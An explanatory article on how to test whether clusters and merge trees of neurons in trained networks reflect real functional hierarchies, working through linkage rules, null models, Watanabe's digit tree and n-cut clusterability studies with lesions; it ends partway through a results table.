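# Checking the functional hierarchies found by clustering or merging neurons in trained networks

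## Clusters, merges and trees of neurons: what is being claimed and how it can be checked

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts called neurons or units. Training adjusts the numbers inside these units until the network performs some task well, such as naming the digit in a picture, but nobody decides what each unit should do. Researchers who want to know how the trained network works therefore often begin by sorting its units into groups. Some then sort the groups into larger groups and interpret the result as a hierarchy of functions, in which a large module (a group of units that together carry out one function) contains smaller modules with narrower functions.

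That reading is a claim about the network, but most procedures for clustering or merging neurons return groups of some kind whatever the network is like. Only further checks can show how much of a published hierarchy comes from the network and how much from the method.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

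h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 1 and 2, incoming weights 3 and −1 and no bias, the unit outputs 3 − 2 = 1. This output, called the unit's activation, varies with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it and sends its activations to the next. Each receiving unit applies its own weight to each activation, and the weights applied to a unit's activation are that unit's outgoing weights. Researchers mostly cluster units in the hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the final answer. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image, a unit means one channel, which consists of all the outputs of one filter.

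Units can be grouped by their weights or by their activations. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish structural modules, whose units are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest, from functional modules, defined by the activations or the information they carry. The two may often coincide, but Lange and colleagues cite experiments in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not guarantee that the modules processed information separately. They add that distinct functions often need to share information, since knowing what an object is helps in finding where it is. Assigning a function to a cluster found in the weights therefore requires separate evidence.

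Clustering describes a network without changing it. Some methods use "merge" to mean only regrouping units, while others replace two units in the network with a single one. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, they have the same activation h on every input, and a unit in the next layer that weights them by a and b receives ah + bh from them. Deleting one unit and giving the other the outgoing weight a + b doesn't change the network's behaviour, because the next layer then receives (a + b)h, which equals ah + bh. If the incoming weights are only nearly identical, the replacement introduces an error, and each later merge works on a network slightly different from the trained one.

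### A merge tree for four units

Most of the trees in this literature come from agglomerative clustering, which starts with each unit in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. Suppose a researcher describes each of four units by a single number, its average activation on pictures of a 7, and gets 0 for unit A, 2 for B, 5 for C and 9 for D. (Real methods use many numbers per unit.) The distance between two units is the difference between their numbers. A and B are closest, with a distance of 2, so they merge first.

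One of the things to compare is now a cluster, so the researcher needs a formula for the distance between clusters, called the linkage rule. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair of members, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's method, also common, joins the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The choice of rule determines what happens to C.

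| Linkage rule | Distance from {A, B} to C | Distance from C to D | Second merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 4 | C joins A and B |
| Complete | 5 | 4 | C joins D |
| Average | 4 | 4 | a tie |

Under single linkage, D joins last, at distance 4, and the tree is a chain. Under complete linkage, the tree has two pairs, which merge at distance 9. Under average linkage, there is a tie, so the tree depends on which pair the software merges first. This is a small case of order dependence. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025) note in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* that ties can make several sequences of merges equally valid.

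The merge tree, or dendrogram, records the merges and their distances. Cutting the tree at some height and keeping the branches below the cut gives a definite set of groups. For the same four numbers, cutting the single-linkage tree at 3.5 gives {A, B, C} and {D}, while cutting the complete-linkage tree at 5 gives {A, B} and {C, D}.

Nothing about 0, 2, 5 and 9 suggests groups, since the gaps between them just widen. The procedure still returns a full tree because it keeps merging until one cluster is left. This takes N − 1 merges for N units, as *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) explains, and the basic procedure has no step at which it could stop and report that there are no groups. Random numbers produce nested clusters too, so the existence of a tree proves nothing about the network.

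Statisticians have built tests for this. Kimes and colleagues take one join in the tree and fit a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to all the points below it. They then draw 1,000 artificial datasets from that cloud, cluster each in the same way, and calculate the share that split at least as strongly as the real data. In their worked example, which joins groups of 43 and 53 points, the share was 2 per cent by one measure of strength and zero by another. A low share is evidence that the points do not come from a single Gaussian cloud. This is slightly weaker than evidence for two groups, because a single lopsided cloud would not be Gaussian either.

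Using the same data to find two clusters and then to test whether they differ is also a problem, which statisticians call double dipping. A procedure that selects for gaps will produce clusters with gaps between them. Wu and colleagues address this by adding a little randomness to the choice of each merge. They can then calculate, for every merge in the tree, how surprising the difference between the two clusters would be if all their points shared one true mean, accounting for the earlier search for clusters.

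Even a sound test of a merge assumes a description of the units and a linkage rule. Justifying those choices is a less statistical problem. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, concedes that there is no way to determine which criterion best clusters a trained network, because interpretability cannot be expressed as a formula.

### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

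Even if a tree reflects something real, it is not obvious what sort of hierarchy it is, because the literature uses the word "hierarchy" in at least three ways.

Watanabe's hierarchy consists of clusters nested within larger clusters. Units whose activations correlate with the inputs and outputs in much the same way form a small cluster, and small clusters with roughly similar correlations form a larger one. A small cluster does not pass signals to the larger one that contains it.

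*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) uses "hierarchy" to mean that simple sub-functions in early layers supply the inputs to more complex ones later. For example, in a network that must report whether switches 1 and 2 are both on, or switches 3 and 4 are both on, one early unit might check the first pair, another might check the second, and a later unit might compute the "or". The later unit depends on both early ones, but the two early units can have quite different activations, so a tree built on similarity might put them far apart. Patil and colleagues say it is unclear whether the structures found in earlier work on clustering units reflect the hierarchy of sub-functions in the task.

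In work on language models, "hierarchy" often refers to meaning, with narrow concepts grouped under broad ones. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) extract features, each a weighted combination of neurons, and find that features for JavaScript and Python combine into one for programming in general. This does not show whether the model recognises Python before or after it recognises programming.

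Neuroscientists ran into the same confusion earlier. In *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) count at least four uses of the word "hierarchy" in their field. Their main example is a famous wiring diagram of the visual areas of the primate brain, which sorts the areas into levels by the cortical layers where the connections between them begin and end. The levels are not steps away from the eye, though audiences tend to read them that way. The number of steps from the retina helps predict how soon each area responds to a stimulus, but the levels do not. The diagram is also not unique, since hundreds of thousands of different arrangements satisfy its sorting rule equally well, each with the minimum of six violations.

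### Units that respond to unrelated things

A tree gives each unit exactly one place, which would be reasonable if each unit had one function, but many have several. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a unit in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no shared feature that anyone has identified. Such units are called polysemantic, and they are not rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron among the neurons one group examined in a small language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, treats polysemanticity as a main reason why networks do not divide naturally into neurons.

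Clustering has trouble with units that respond to more than one thing. Suppose a network is shown one picture of a cat and one of a car. A cat unit has activations (1, 0), a car unit (0, 1) and a mixed unit (1, 1). The mixed unit is at distance 1 from each of the others, which are about 1.4 apart. The tree must join it to one of them, and either choice leaves half of what the unit does out of the description. If the mixed unit is put in the cat cluster and a researcher switches that cluster off, recognition of cars may suffer as well, and the cluster will look less specialised than the cat unit in it is.

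Letting a unit belong partly to several clusters helps somewhat. The scoring formula that Lange and colleagues use would allow this, but a unit's shares must add up to one. The features of Shafran and colleagues can overlap freely. For example, those for the different weekdays share a core set of units and differ in a few others. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) take a more radical approach in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Instead of sorting units, they look for modules among subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of all the units' activations. They report clear separation of functions in networks where no single unit is specialised.

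### Five kinds of check

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They criticize researchers for too often treating hypotheses as conclusions. Clustering completes only the first step. Researchers who cluster or merge units use five kinds of check for the testing step.

| Check | What the researcher does | What passing would show |
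|---|---|---|
| Planted structure | Builds a known hierarchy into the task or the network, then runs the procedure | The procedure can recover a hierarchy where there is one. |
| Features known beforehand | Compares the clusters with units whose roles people worked out by other means | The clusters agree with independent knowledge of those units. |
| Lesions | Switches off a cluster and measures what the network can no longer do | The network relies on that cluster for that function. |
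| Null models | Runs the same procedure on a randomised network or a random grouping | The result exceeds what the procedure yields without the structure in question. |
| Repetition | Runs the procedure again on new data, a newly trained network or in a different order | The result does not hang on the accidents of one run. |

When the experimenter plants the hierarchy in the network's weights, a wrong answer means the procedure failed. But if the hierarchy is only in the task, the network may have solved the task in some other way, and a procedure that describes the network correctly will then miss the planted hierarchy.

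Knowledge of individual units also varies in quality. People often label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that this yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions in activation space. As an example of stronger evidence, they cite work on curve detectors in an image network, where researchers tested their account of a detector by replacing its parts with simple handmade substitutes. A hierarchy that agrees with labels tested this way has much better support than one that agrees with labels based only on top-activating inputs.

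Lesions test function most directly, but a single lesion can mislead. If removing a cluster harms task A and spares task B, A may just be the more fragile task. A double dissociation, in which removing one cluster harms A and spares B while removing another harms B and spares A, helps rule this out. A lesion can also make a part seem idle when it matters in the intact network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses lesions that leave behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate.

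*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain responses. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with entirely random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A standard correction for making many comparisons removes this correlation. Harder cases remain, in which an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than in a randomised network. The paper's basic remedy is to run the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For clusters of units, this comparison separates what training produced from what the architecture and data would have produced anyway. Shuffling units among clusters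 of the same sizes provides a different null, which tests whether these particular groups matter.

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis, though repetitions vary in how much they redo. *FlowGenesis* (2026), on networks that develop their own architecture, clusters hidden units by the correlations between their activations, then recomputes those correlations on a second set of examples while keeping the clusters fixed. This can show whether units grouped together on the first set are still correlated on the second. Clustering again and comparing the groups would be a stricter test, and training a new network would be stricter still. Even the strictest repetition cannot expose a bias in the clustering procedure, because the bias recurs each time. For example, complete linkage divides the numbers 0, 2, 5 and 9 into the same two pairs on every run.

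## A tree of hidden units in a digit classifier

In 2018, Chihiro Watanabe of the Japanese telecoms company NTT published a method that arranges the hidden units of a trained network in a merge tree and describes each cluster. The procedure is simple enough to follow by hand, and the published interpretation gives enough detail to test.

The tree method grew out of an earlier one that gave clusters at only one resolution. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, counted two units as connected if the weight between them was larger than some threshold, then grouped the units in each layer that had similar connections to the neighbouring layers. To test this, they generated data from three separate small networks, trained one larger network on all of it, and recovered the three parts. When they added random bundles of connections between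 the three source networks, the method still recovered the parts almost correctly with up to seven bundles, but not with eight or more. They also trained 300 networks to see whether those that divided more cleanly made smaller errors on new data. They did in most settings with artificial data (the correlation was −0.58 in one of them), but there was no relationship with statistics on Japanese municipalities (−0.028). Watanabe later objected that clusters from such methods can change greatly with the number of clusters requested, and that nothing determines the right number. A tree records the clusters for every number, so there is no need to choose one.

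### From a unit to a list of correlations

Watanabe describes a hidden unit by how its activation correlates with everything that enters and leaves the network. For a unit with activation h and an input x, the correlation over all the examples in the dataset is

r = mean[(x − x̄)(h − h̄)] / √( mean[(x − x̄)²] × mean[(h − h̄)²] )

where x̄ and h̄ are the averages of x and h. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the unit tends to be more active when x is high, and negative if it tends to be less active. Putting an output y in place of x gives the unit's correlation with that output. The list of all these correlations is the unit's feature vector, v.

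The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The network has 196 inputs, one per pixel, and 10 outputs, one per digit, so every unit gets a vector of 206 correlations.

Two units can play the same role even if their correlation vectors have opposite signs. Watanabe's networks use the sigmoid function for σ, which maps any sum z to a number between 0 and 1 and satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and incoming weights therefore changes its activation from h to 1 − h. If the unit's outgoing weight was b, changing it to −b and adding b to the receiving unit's bias cancels the effect, because −b(1 − h) + b = bh. The network's outputs stay the same, but every correlation in the unit's vector changes sign. Watanabe calls it natural to treat v and −v as the same role, and that seems right for these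 networks.

Clustering would put v and −v far apart, so Watanabe aligns the signs first. The algorithm picks a unit at random and adds up the cosine similarities between its vector and all the others. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.) If the total is negative, the algorithm flips the vector's sign. It does this 5,000 times. Each flip increases the total similarity among the units, though the final signs may depend on the random order of the picks.

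Suppose a network has one input and one output, and three units have the vectors v1 = (0.8, 0.2), v2 = (0.6, 0.4) and v3 = (−0.7, 0.3). The cosine similarity of v3 is about −0.80 with v1 and −0.55 with v2, so the algorithm flips v3 to (0.7, −0.3) and leaves v1 and v2 unchanged.

One aim of the new method was to show whether a cluster has a positive or negative relationship with each input and output, which the earlier methods could not do. Alignment removes some of this information, because a cluster that correlates positively with "6" and negatively with "7" may then include units that do the reverse. The opposite signs for "6" and "7" are still meaningful, but which of the two is positive is arbitrary.

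### What a merge costs

Watanabe builds the tree with Ward's method. The average of the vectors in a cluster is its centroid, and the error sum of squares (ESS) is the sum of the squared distances from all the units to the centroids of their clusters. It starts at zero, since each unit is then its own centroid. Merging clusters A and B increases it by

ΔESS = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖centroid of A − centroid of B‖²

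where |A| is the number of units in A and ‖…‖² is the squared distance. The procedure always makes the cheapest merge available.

In the example, joining units 1 and 2 increases the within-cluster sum of squares by ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04, less than joining any other pair would, and gives a cluster with centroid (0.7, 0.3). Adding v3 with its original sign would increase the sum by ⅔ × 1.4², or about 1.31. With its sign flipped, the increase is ⅔ × 0.6² = 0.24. Flipping the sign before clustering therefore lowers the top join of the tree by more than 80 per cent.

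The first factor in Ward's formula is ½ for a pair of single units but 5 for a pair of ten-unit clusters, so the same distance between centroids gives a value ten times as large. Ward's method therefore tends to delay merging large clusters, which partly explains why a tree has a few sizeable branches at the top.

The distance also gives each of the 206 correlations the same weight, and 196 of them concern pixels, so the clusters probably reflect what the units respond to much more than which digits they help to recognise. This matters because Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the groups that these two criteria produce.

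### The digit tree and the vegetable tree

Watanabe trained the digit network on 500 images of each digit and cut its tree to give 4, 8 and 16 clusters. Watanabe described each cluster by its centroid. The table lists the clusters that Watanabe interpreted.

| Cluster | Part of | Correlation with pixels | Correlation with outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Black pixels in the shape of a 6, white in the shape of a 7 | Positive for 6, negative for 7 |
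| 2 | | Negative in the shape of a 9, positive elsewhere | Positive for 2 and 6, negative for 0, 4 and 9 |
| 3 | | Positive on the left | Positive for 0, 4 and 6, negative for 3 and 7 |
| 4 | | A region in the shape of a 0 | Larger for 0 than for other digits |
| 7 | 2 | Like cluster 2, and strong in the lower area | Mainly 5 and 6 |
| 8 | 2 | An area in the shape of a 9 | Mainly 2 |
| 9 | 2 | Positive from upper right to lower left | Negative for 4 and 9 |
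| 17 | 8 | Upper part and lower right | All weaker than 0.2 |
| 18 | 8 | Almost the same as cluster 8 | Almost the same as cluster 8 |

Cluster 2 is associated with 2s and 6s, and it contains one cluster associated mainly with 2s and another associated with 5s and 6s. This pattern looks like a functional hierarchy, but it follows from how centroids are calculated. The centroid of a cluster is always the average of the centroids of its parts, weighted by their sizes. Even if the units were sorted into clusters and subclusters at random, each parent would look like a blend of its children, and each child like a more specific version of its parent.

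If cluster 18 is almost the same as its parent, cluster 17 can hardly have affected the parent's average, most likely because it has few units. The split between clusters 17 and 18 probably separated a few weakly correlated units from the rest, rather than dividing a function into two narrower ones. Ward's method records this in the tree in the same way as any other split.

The second network predicted a month's consumer price indices for taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months of data. Watanabe cut this tree at 3, 6 and 12 clusters. The three largest clusters have similar correlations with the outputs (lowest for radish and highest for carrot) but differ in their inputs, as one would expect if inputs dominate the distance. Cluster 1 correlates most with prices one month earlier and one, two and three years earlier. Cluster 2 correlates about equally with prices in almost all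 months, and cluster 3 correlates most with prices 8, 20 and 32 months earlier.

Further down the tree, cluster 1 divides into a part that Watanabe considers mainly useful for predicting taro and a part that affects the predictions for the three vegetables more equally. Cluster 3 contains a group of three smaller clusters. One correlates positively with taro and carrot and negatively with radish, and another mainly predicts radish. The third cluster's correlations with the outputs are all below 0.2 in absolute value, so Watanabe concludes that it "does not significantly affect the prediction result".

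### Descriptions made from the same numbers as the clusters

Watanabe interprets the clusters by inspecting their centroids by eye. This is double dipping, because the centroids are averages of the same correlations that produced the clusters. They accurately summarise which units were grouped together, but they are not evidence that the units form separate groups.

Clustering can create apparent differences between groups even when the data contain no groups. In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) drew 200 numbers from a single bell curve, divided them in two with Ward's method, and applied a t-test, the standard test of whether two groups have different averages. Over 2,000 such datasets, the test kept finding false differences. Wu and colleagues used the uncorrected kind of test to decide how many clusters a dataset contains. In 2,000 datasets that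 each came from a single cloud of points, it found more than one cluster 61 per cent of the time, compared with below 1 per cent for their corrected test. Watanabe applied no test, so readers have to judge by eye whether the clusters really differ, a judgement that a t-test gets wrong.

Forming the clusters on half of the data and comparing them on the other half does not solve the problem either, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) explain in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. Each point in the second half must be assigned to a cluster before the comparison, and the natural way to do this is to see which clustered points it resembles. This assignment uses the same values that the test will compare, so the false positives return. Holding back half of the units in a network would have the same problem.

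Watanabe could have held back half of the images, fixed the clusters found on the other half, and recalculated the correlations on the held-back images. This would show whether noise in the first set of images had shaped the groups, but not whether the units form distinct groups at all. If the units vary smoothly from one kind to another, Ward's method will still divide them, and the resulting clusters will differ from each other on the new images just as they did on the old ones.

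### Correlation without use

Watanabe defines the correlations as the "effect" of an input on a unit and of a unit on an output, but a correlation can exist without any effect. For example, a unit might respond to a round stroke at the bottom left of the image but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it would not change the network's behavior. The unit would still be active on most 6s, and the "6" output is high on 6s, so the two would correlate strongly, and someone using Watanabe's method would describe the unit as supporting recognition of 6s.

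A unit can also affect an output without being correlated with it. Suppose an output should be high when exactly one of two units is active, and the four combinations of active and inactive are equally common. Each unit then has zero correlation with the output, but the network can't do the task without both. So the third vegetable cluster's weak correlations don't show that it has little effect on the predictions.

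A unit's correlation with an output can even have the opposite sign to its influence on that output. A unit might be active on 7s and slightly lower the "7" output, while other units raise it much more. Its correlation with "7" would then be positive although its influence is negative. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, point out that a highly active unit can inhibit a network's output and that activations alone do not reveal this. They instead calculate each unit's contribution, which in its simplest form is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. An activation of 0.9 and a rate of −2 give a contribution of −1.8. In a large image classifier, they grouped channels by contribution and, separately, by activation. They had to remove fewer channels to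 abolish recognition of a given class when they chose them from the contribution groups than from the activation groups.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured the selectivity of each unit in an MNIST digit classifier by comparing its average activation on the digit that activated it most with its average on the others. They then switched off units one at a time. A unit's selectivity barely predicted the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095), and many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. Their measure is not the same as Watanabe's, and removing a single unit can underestimate its role if others do the same job. But the result makes it hard to assume that if a unit tracks a digit, the network needs that unit to recognise the digit.

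The inputs have a similar problem, which is visible in the vegetable tree. Watanabe reports clusters that correlate with prices 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, others with prices 5, 17 and 29 months earlier, and others with prices about 6, 18 and 30 months earlier. The lags in each set are twelve months apart. If vegetable prices follow the seasons, the price 8 months ago resembles the price 20 months ago, and a unit that reads only one of them will correlate with both. The pattern could therefore come mostly from the price data rather than from the network. Neighbouring pixels in images of digits also tend to have similar values, so a unit that reads a few pixels will correlate with a whole region, and regions of digit images look like parts of digits.

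### The comparisons in the appendices

One of the two comparisons in the paper's appendices is with an earlier method from the same group, which also produces clusters but uses only the size of each unit's relationships with inputs and outputs. Watanabe ran the earlier method with 16 clusters for the digits and 12 for the vegetables, looked at the results side by side, and judged that the earlier method captured less detail because it ignores signs. That is a fair judgment about detail, but a more detailed description isn't necessarily more accurate.

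The other compares trees made with and without sign alignment. The aligned tree is lower, which Watanabe takes as confirmation that the algorithm made the vectors more similar. It did, but the algorithm maximises similarity, so it would generally lower a tree of random vectors too.

Neither comparison uses a null model. Watanabe did not build a tree from an untrained network, which would have shown how many of the digit-shaped regions come from the images alone. Watanabe also did not build one from a second trained network to check whether cluster 8 would reappear.

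Watanabe adds that without a criterion for the best clustering, interpretation methods cannot be compared quantitatively, and calls a statistical evaluation important future work. Watanabe and colleagues had already called for a statistical test in 2017, noting that what one learns from the clusters depends on the analyst as well as the data. In a 2024 Japanese-language overview, *深層学習モデルを説明するための技術開発* (roughly, "Developing techniques to explain deep learning models"), Watanabe writes that a different description of the units or a different clustering method yields different modules, and that researchers still do not agree on what it means to have interpreted a model.

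But several useful checks don't need a definition of interpretability. The planted test of 2017 only required knowing which three networks had generated the data, and Watanabe could have tested the tree in a similar way, with a planted hierarchy. Another check would be to switch off cluster 8 and see whether the network stops recognising 2s.

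## Clusters in the weight graph, tested by removing neurons

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities found clusters using only a network's weights. They tested the clusters against a null model and with lesions; Watanabe had used neither test on the digit tree. They studied small networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and larger ones the next year, then measured what a network loses when a cluster is removed.

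### From weights to clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph. Each unit, input pixel and output is a point, and an edge joins two points wherever the network has a weight between them. The strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight. The graph leaves out biases. In a convolutional network, the points are channels, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter that links two channels. Units in the same layer have no edges between them, so they can share a cluster only through units they both connect to.

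A good cluster has strong edges inside and weak edges to everything else. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this:

n-cut = Σ (strength of edges leaving the cluster) / (volume of the cluster)

The sum runs over all clusters. A cluster's volume is the sum, over its units, of the total strength of each unit's edges. If the terms were not divided by volume, the partition that minimizes the sum would often separate one weakly connected unit from all the others.

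Suppose units A and B are in one layer and C and D in the next. The weight from A to C is 4, the weight from B to D is −4, and the weights from A to D and from B to C are both 1. The absolute weights of the edges at each unit add up to 5, so any pair of units has a volume of 10.

| Clusters | Strength leaving each cluster | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 2 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| {A, D} and {B, C} | 8 | 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6 |
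| {A, B} and {C, D} | 10 | 10/10 + 10/10 = 2 |

If we pick a cluster at random and follow one of its edges, choosing strong edges more often, the probability of ending up outside the cluster is the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. For {A, C} and {B, D}, this probability is 20 per cent.

No practical algorithm can find the lowest n-cut in a large network, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix, A holds the edge strengths and D holds each unit's total edge strength. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every unit, and when its eigenvalue is small, strongly connected units get similar numbers. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to every unit, so it doesn't separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to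 units A and C and −1 to units B and D.

To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each unit's k entries in them as its coordinates. A and C are at (1, 1), and B and D are at (1, −1). Then k-means, a standard method, groups nearby points. It places k centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The random start can affect the result. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable for their largest networks, and there they ran k-means from 100 random starts instead of the usual 10 and kept the best result.

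The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, beforehand, and the output is a flat partition rather than a tree. The clusters for k = 4 need not be unions of the clusters for k = 7. Tests on these partitions can therefore support or undermine the claim that a network has modules, but they do not test a functional hierarchy.

### Shuffling the weights

A low n-cut means little until it is compared with the n-cuts of the same network with its weights shuffled. There are six ways to arrange the example's weights of 4, 4, 1 and 1 (ignoring signs) on its four connections. The best division into two clusters has an n-cut of 0.4 for two of these arrangements and about 1.10 for the other four. The original arrangement is one of the two with 0.4, so a random shuffle matches it a third of the time, and its n-cut is poor evidence of any structure beyond some weights being larger than others.

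*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* applies this test to networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers trained each network, then pruned small weights until 90 per cent of all weights were gone. They pruned because pressure to save connections may be why biological networks are modular. They divided each network into four clusters, then made 320 copies of it with the weights shuffled within each layer and clustered each copy the same way.

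| Images | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST (digits) | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, here in grey) | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. Even the Fashion-MNIST result is small in absolute terms. The chance of leaving a cluster was about 50 per cent in the shuffled networks and 47 per cent in the trained ones, and the paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic".

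The results also depend on the number of clusters. They were much the same with seven or ten clusters as with four, but reversed with two. With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network beat all its shuffles, while nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did.

A stricter test leaves the pruned connections in place and shuffles only the surviving weights. Seven of ten MNIST networks beat every such shuffle, but the only Fashion-MNIST networks that did were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. For the others, between 3 and 25 per cent of the shuffles did at least as well as the real network. Much of the structure in these networks therefore lies in which connections survived. That structure is still real, because it results from training and pruning, but the sizes of the remaining weights add less to it than the first test might suggest.

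The most awkward result for a functional reading comes from networks that memorised noise. The researchers trained ten networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels until they had memorised them. All ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Networks trained on 60,000 such images, too many to memorise, were not more clusterable than their shuffles. So clusters in the weights come with learning, but the learning need not involve any sub-functions that a person could name, since it is hard to say what those would be for arbitrary labels.

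Filan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 clusters, 50 shuffles and more kinds of network. Every fully connected network they trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, either with dropout or with no measures against overfitting, beat all its shuffles, but none did when they added an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. None of the pruned small convolutional networks passed. Nearly all the larger convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 that passed had been trained with both dropout and pruning.

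They also tested six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99. The difference was sometimes small. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, while its shuffles averaged 4.19.

To test whether clusters arise because parts of a network compute different things, Filan and colleagues built a task with separable parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the halves separately before combining them. All ten networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, compared with five of ten when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. In a second test, however, networks that learned to classify both digits and patterns of lines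 were no more clusterable than networks that learned only the lines.

### Removing one cluster at a time

None of this shows that the clusters have a function. The 2020 paper began to test that on one Fashion-MNIST network, divided into ten clusters. Each cluster spans several layers, so the researchers removed only the part of a cluster that lay in one layer. They compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing each of 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Removing one part, which held a quarter of the first layer's units, lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points for random groups of that size. Nine of the 24 parts met the paper's criteria for importance, which required a part to contain at least 5 per cent of the layer's units and its removal to lower accuracy by more than one point and by more than removing any of the 100 random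 groups.

The researchers then removed parts in pairs to find dependencies between them. If removing either an early part X or a later part Y does damage, but removing Y does no further damage once X is gone, they infer that Y gets its information from X. This is the nearest their work comes to showing a hierarchy in which modules feed other modules, but the inference is shaky. X and Y might instead send separate signals to a later unit that needs both. Removing X would then be enough to stop that unit from working, so removing Y as well would do no further damage, even though Y received nothing from X.

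In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made the lesion test systematic. They clustered each network in four ways, building the graph from either weights or activations and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. In the activation graph, the strength of an edge is the squared rank correlation between two units' activations over a set of images, so the sign is lost here too. They used 32 clusters for ImageNet networks and 16 for smaller ones, split the clusters by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

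They measured two properties. A group is important if the network's accuracy drops when they remove it. A group is coherent if its units deal with the same thing, which they measured in several ways:

- The class range is the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class minus the drop for the least-affected one. A high value suggests a group that serves particular classes.
- The image score starts from a synthetic image, which an optimiser adjusts to drive the group's units as hard as possible. A high score means that one picture can drive them all. Strongly negative sums count as well as positive ones.
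- The output entropy tests whether the network assigns that synthetic image confidently to one class.

### How clusters can be important unusually often but not on average

Hod and colleagues summarise the comparisons with two numbers. The first, the Fisher statistic, is the average of −ln p over all the groups in a network, where p is a group's percentile rank among its 19 controls and is low for groups that score high. A group that scores higher than all 19 controls has a p of 0.025 and contributes 3.69, while one that scores lower than all of them contributes 0.03. If the clusters were no different from random groups, the average would be 0.98.

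The second number, the effect measure, is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's score and μ is the mean score of its controls. It lies between 0 and 2, and a group that scores the same as the mean of its controls gets 1.

The table gives the results for clustering the whole network at once. Each cell shows the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks.

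| Network | Graph | Accuracy drop | Class range | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| | Activations | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.34 / 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
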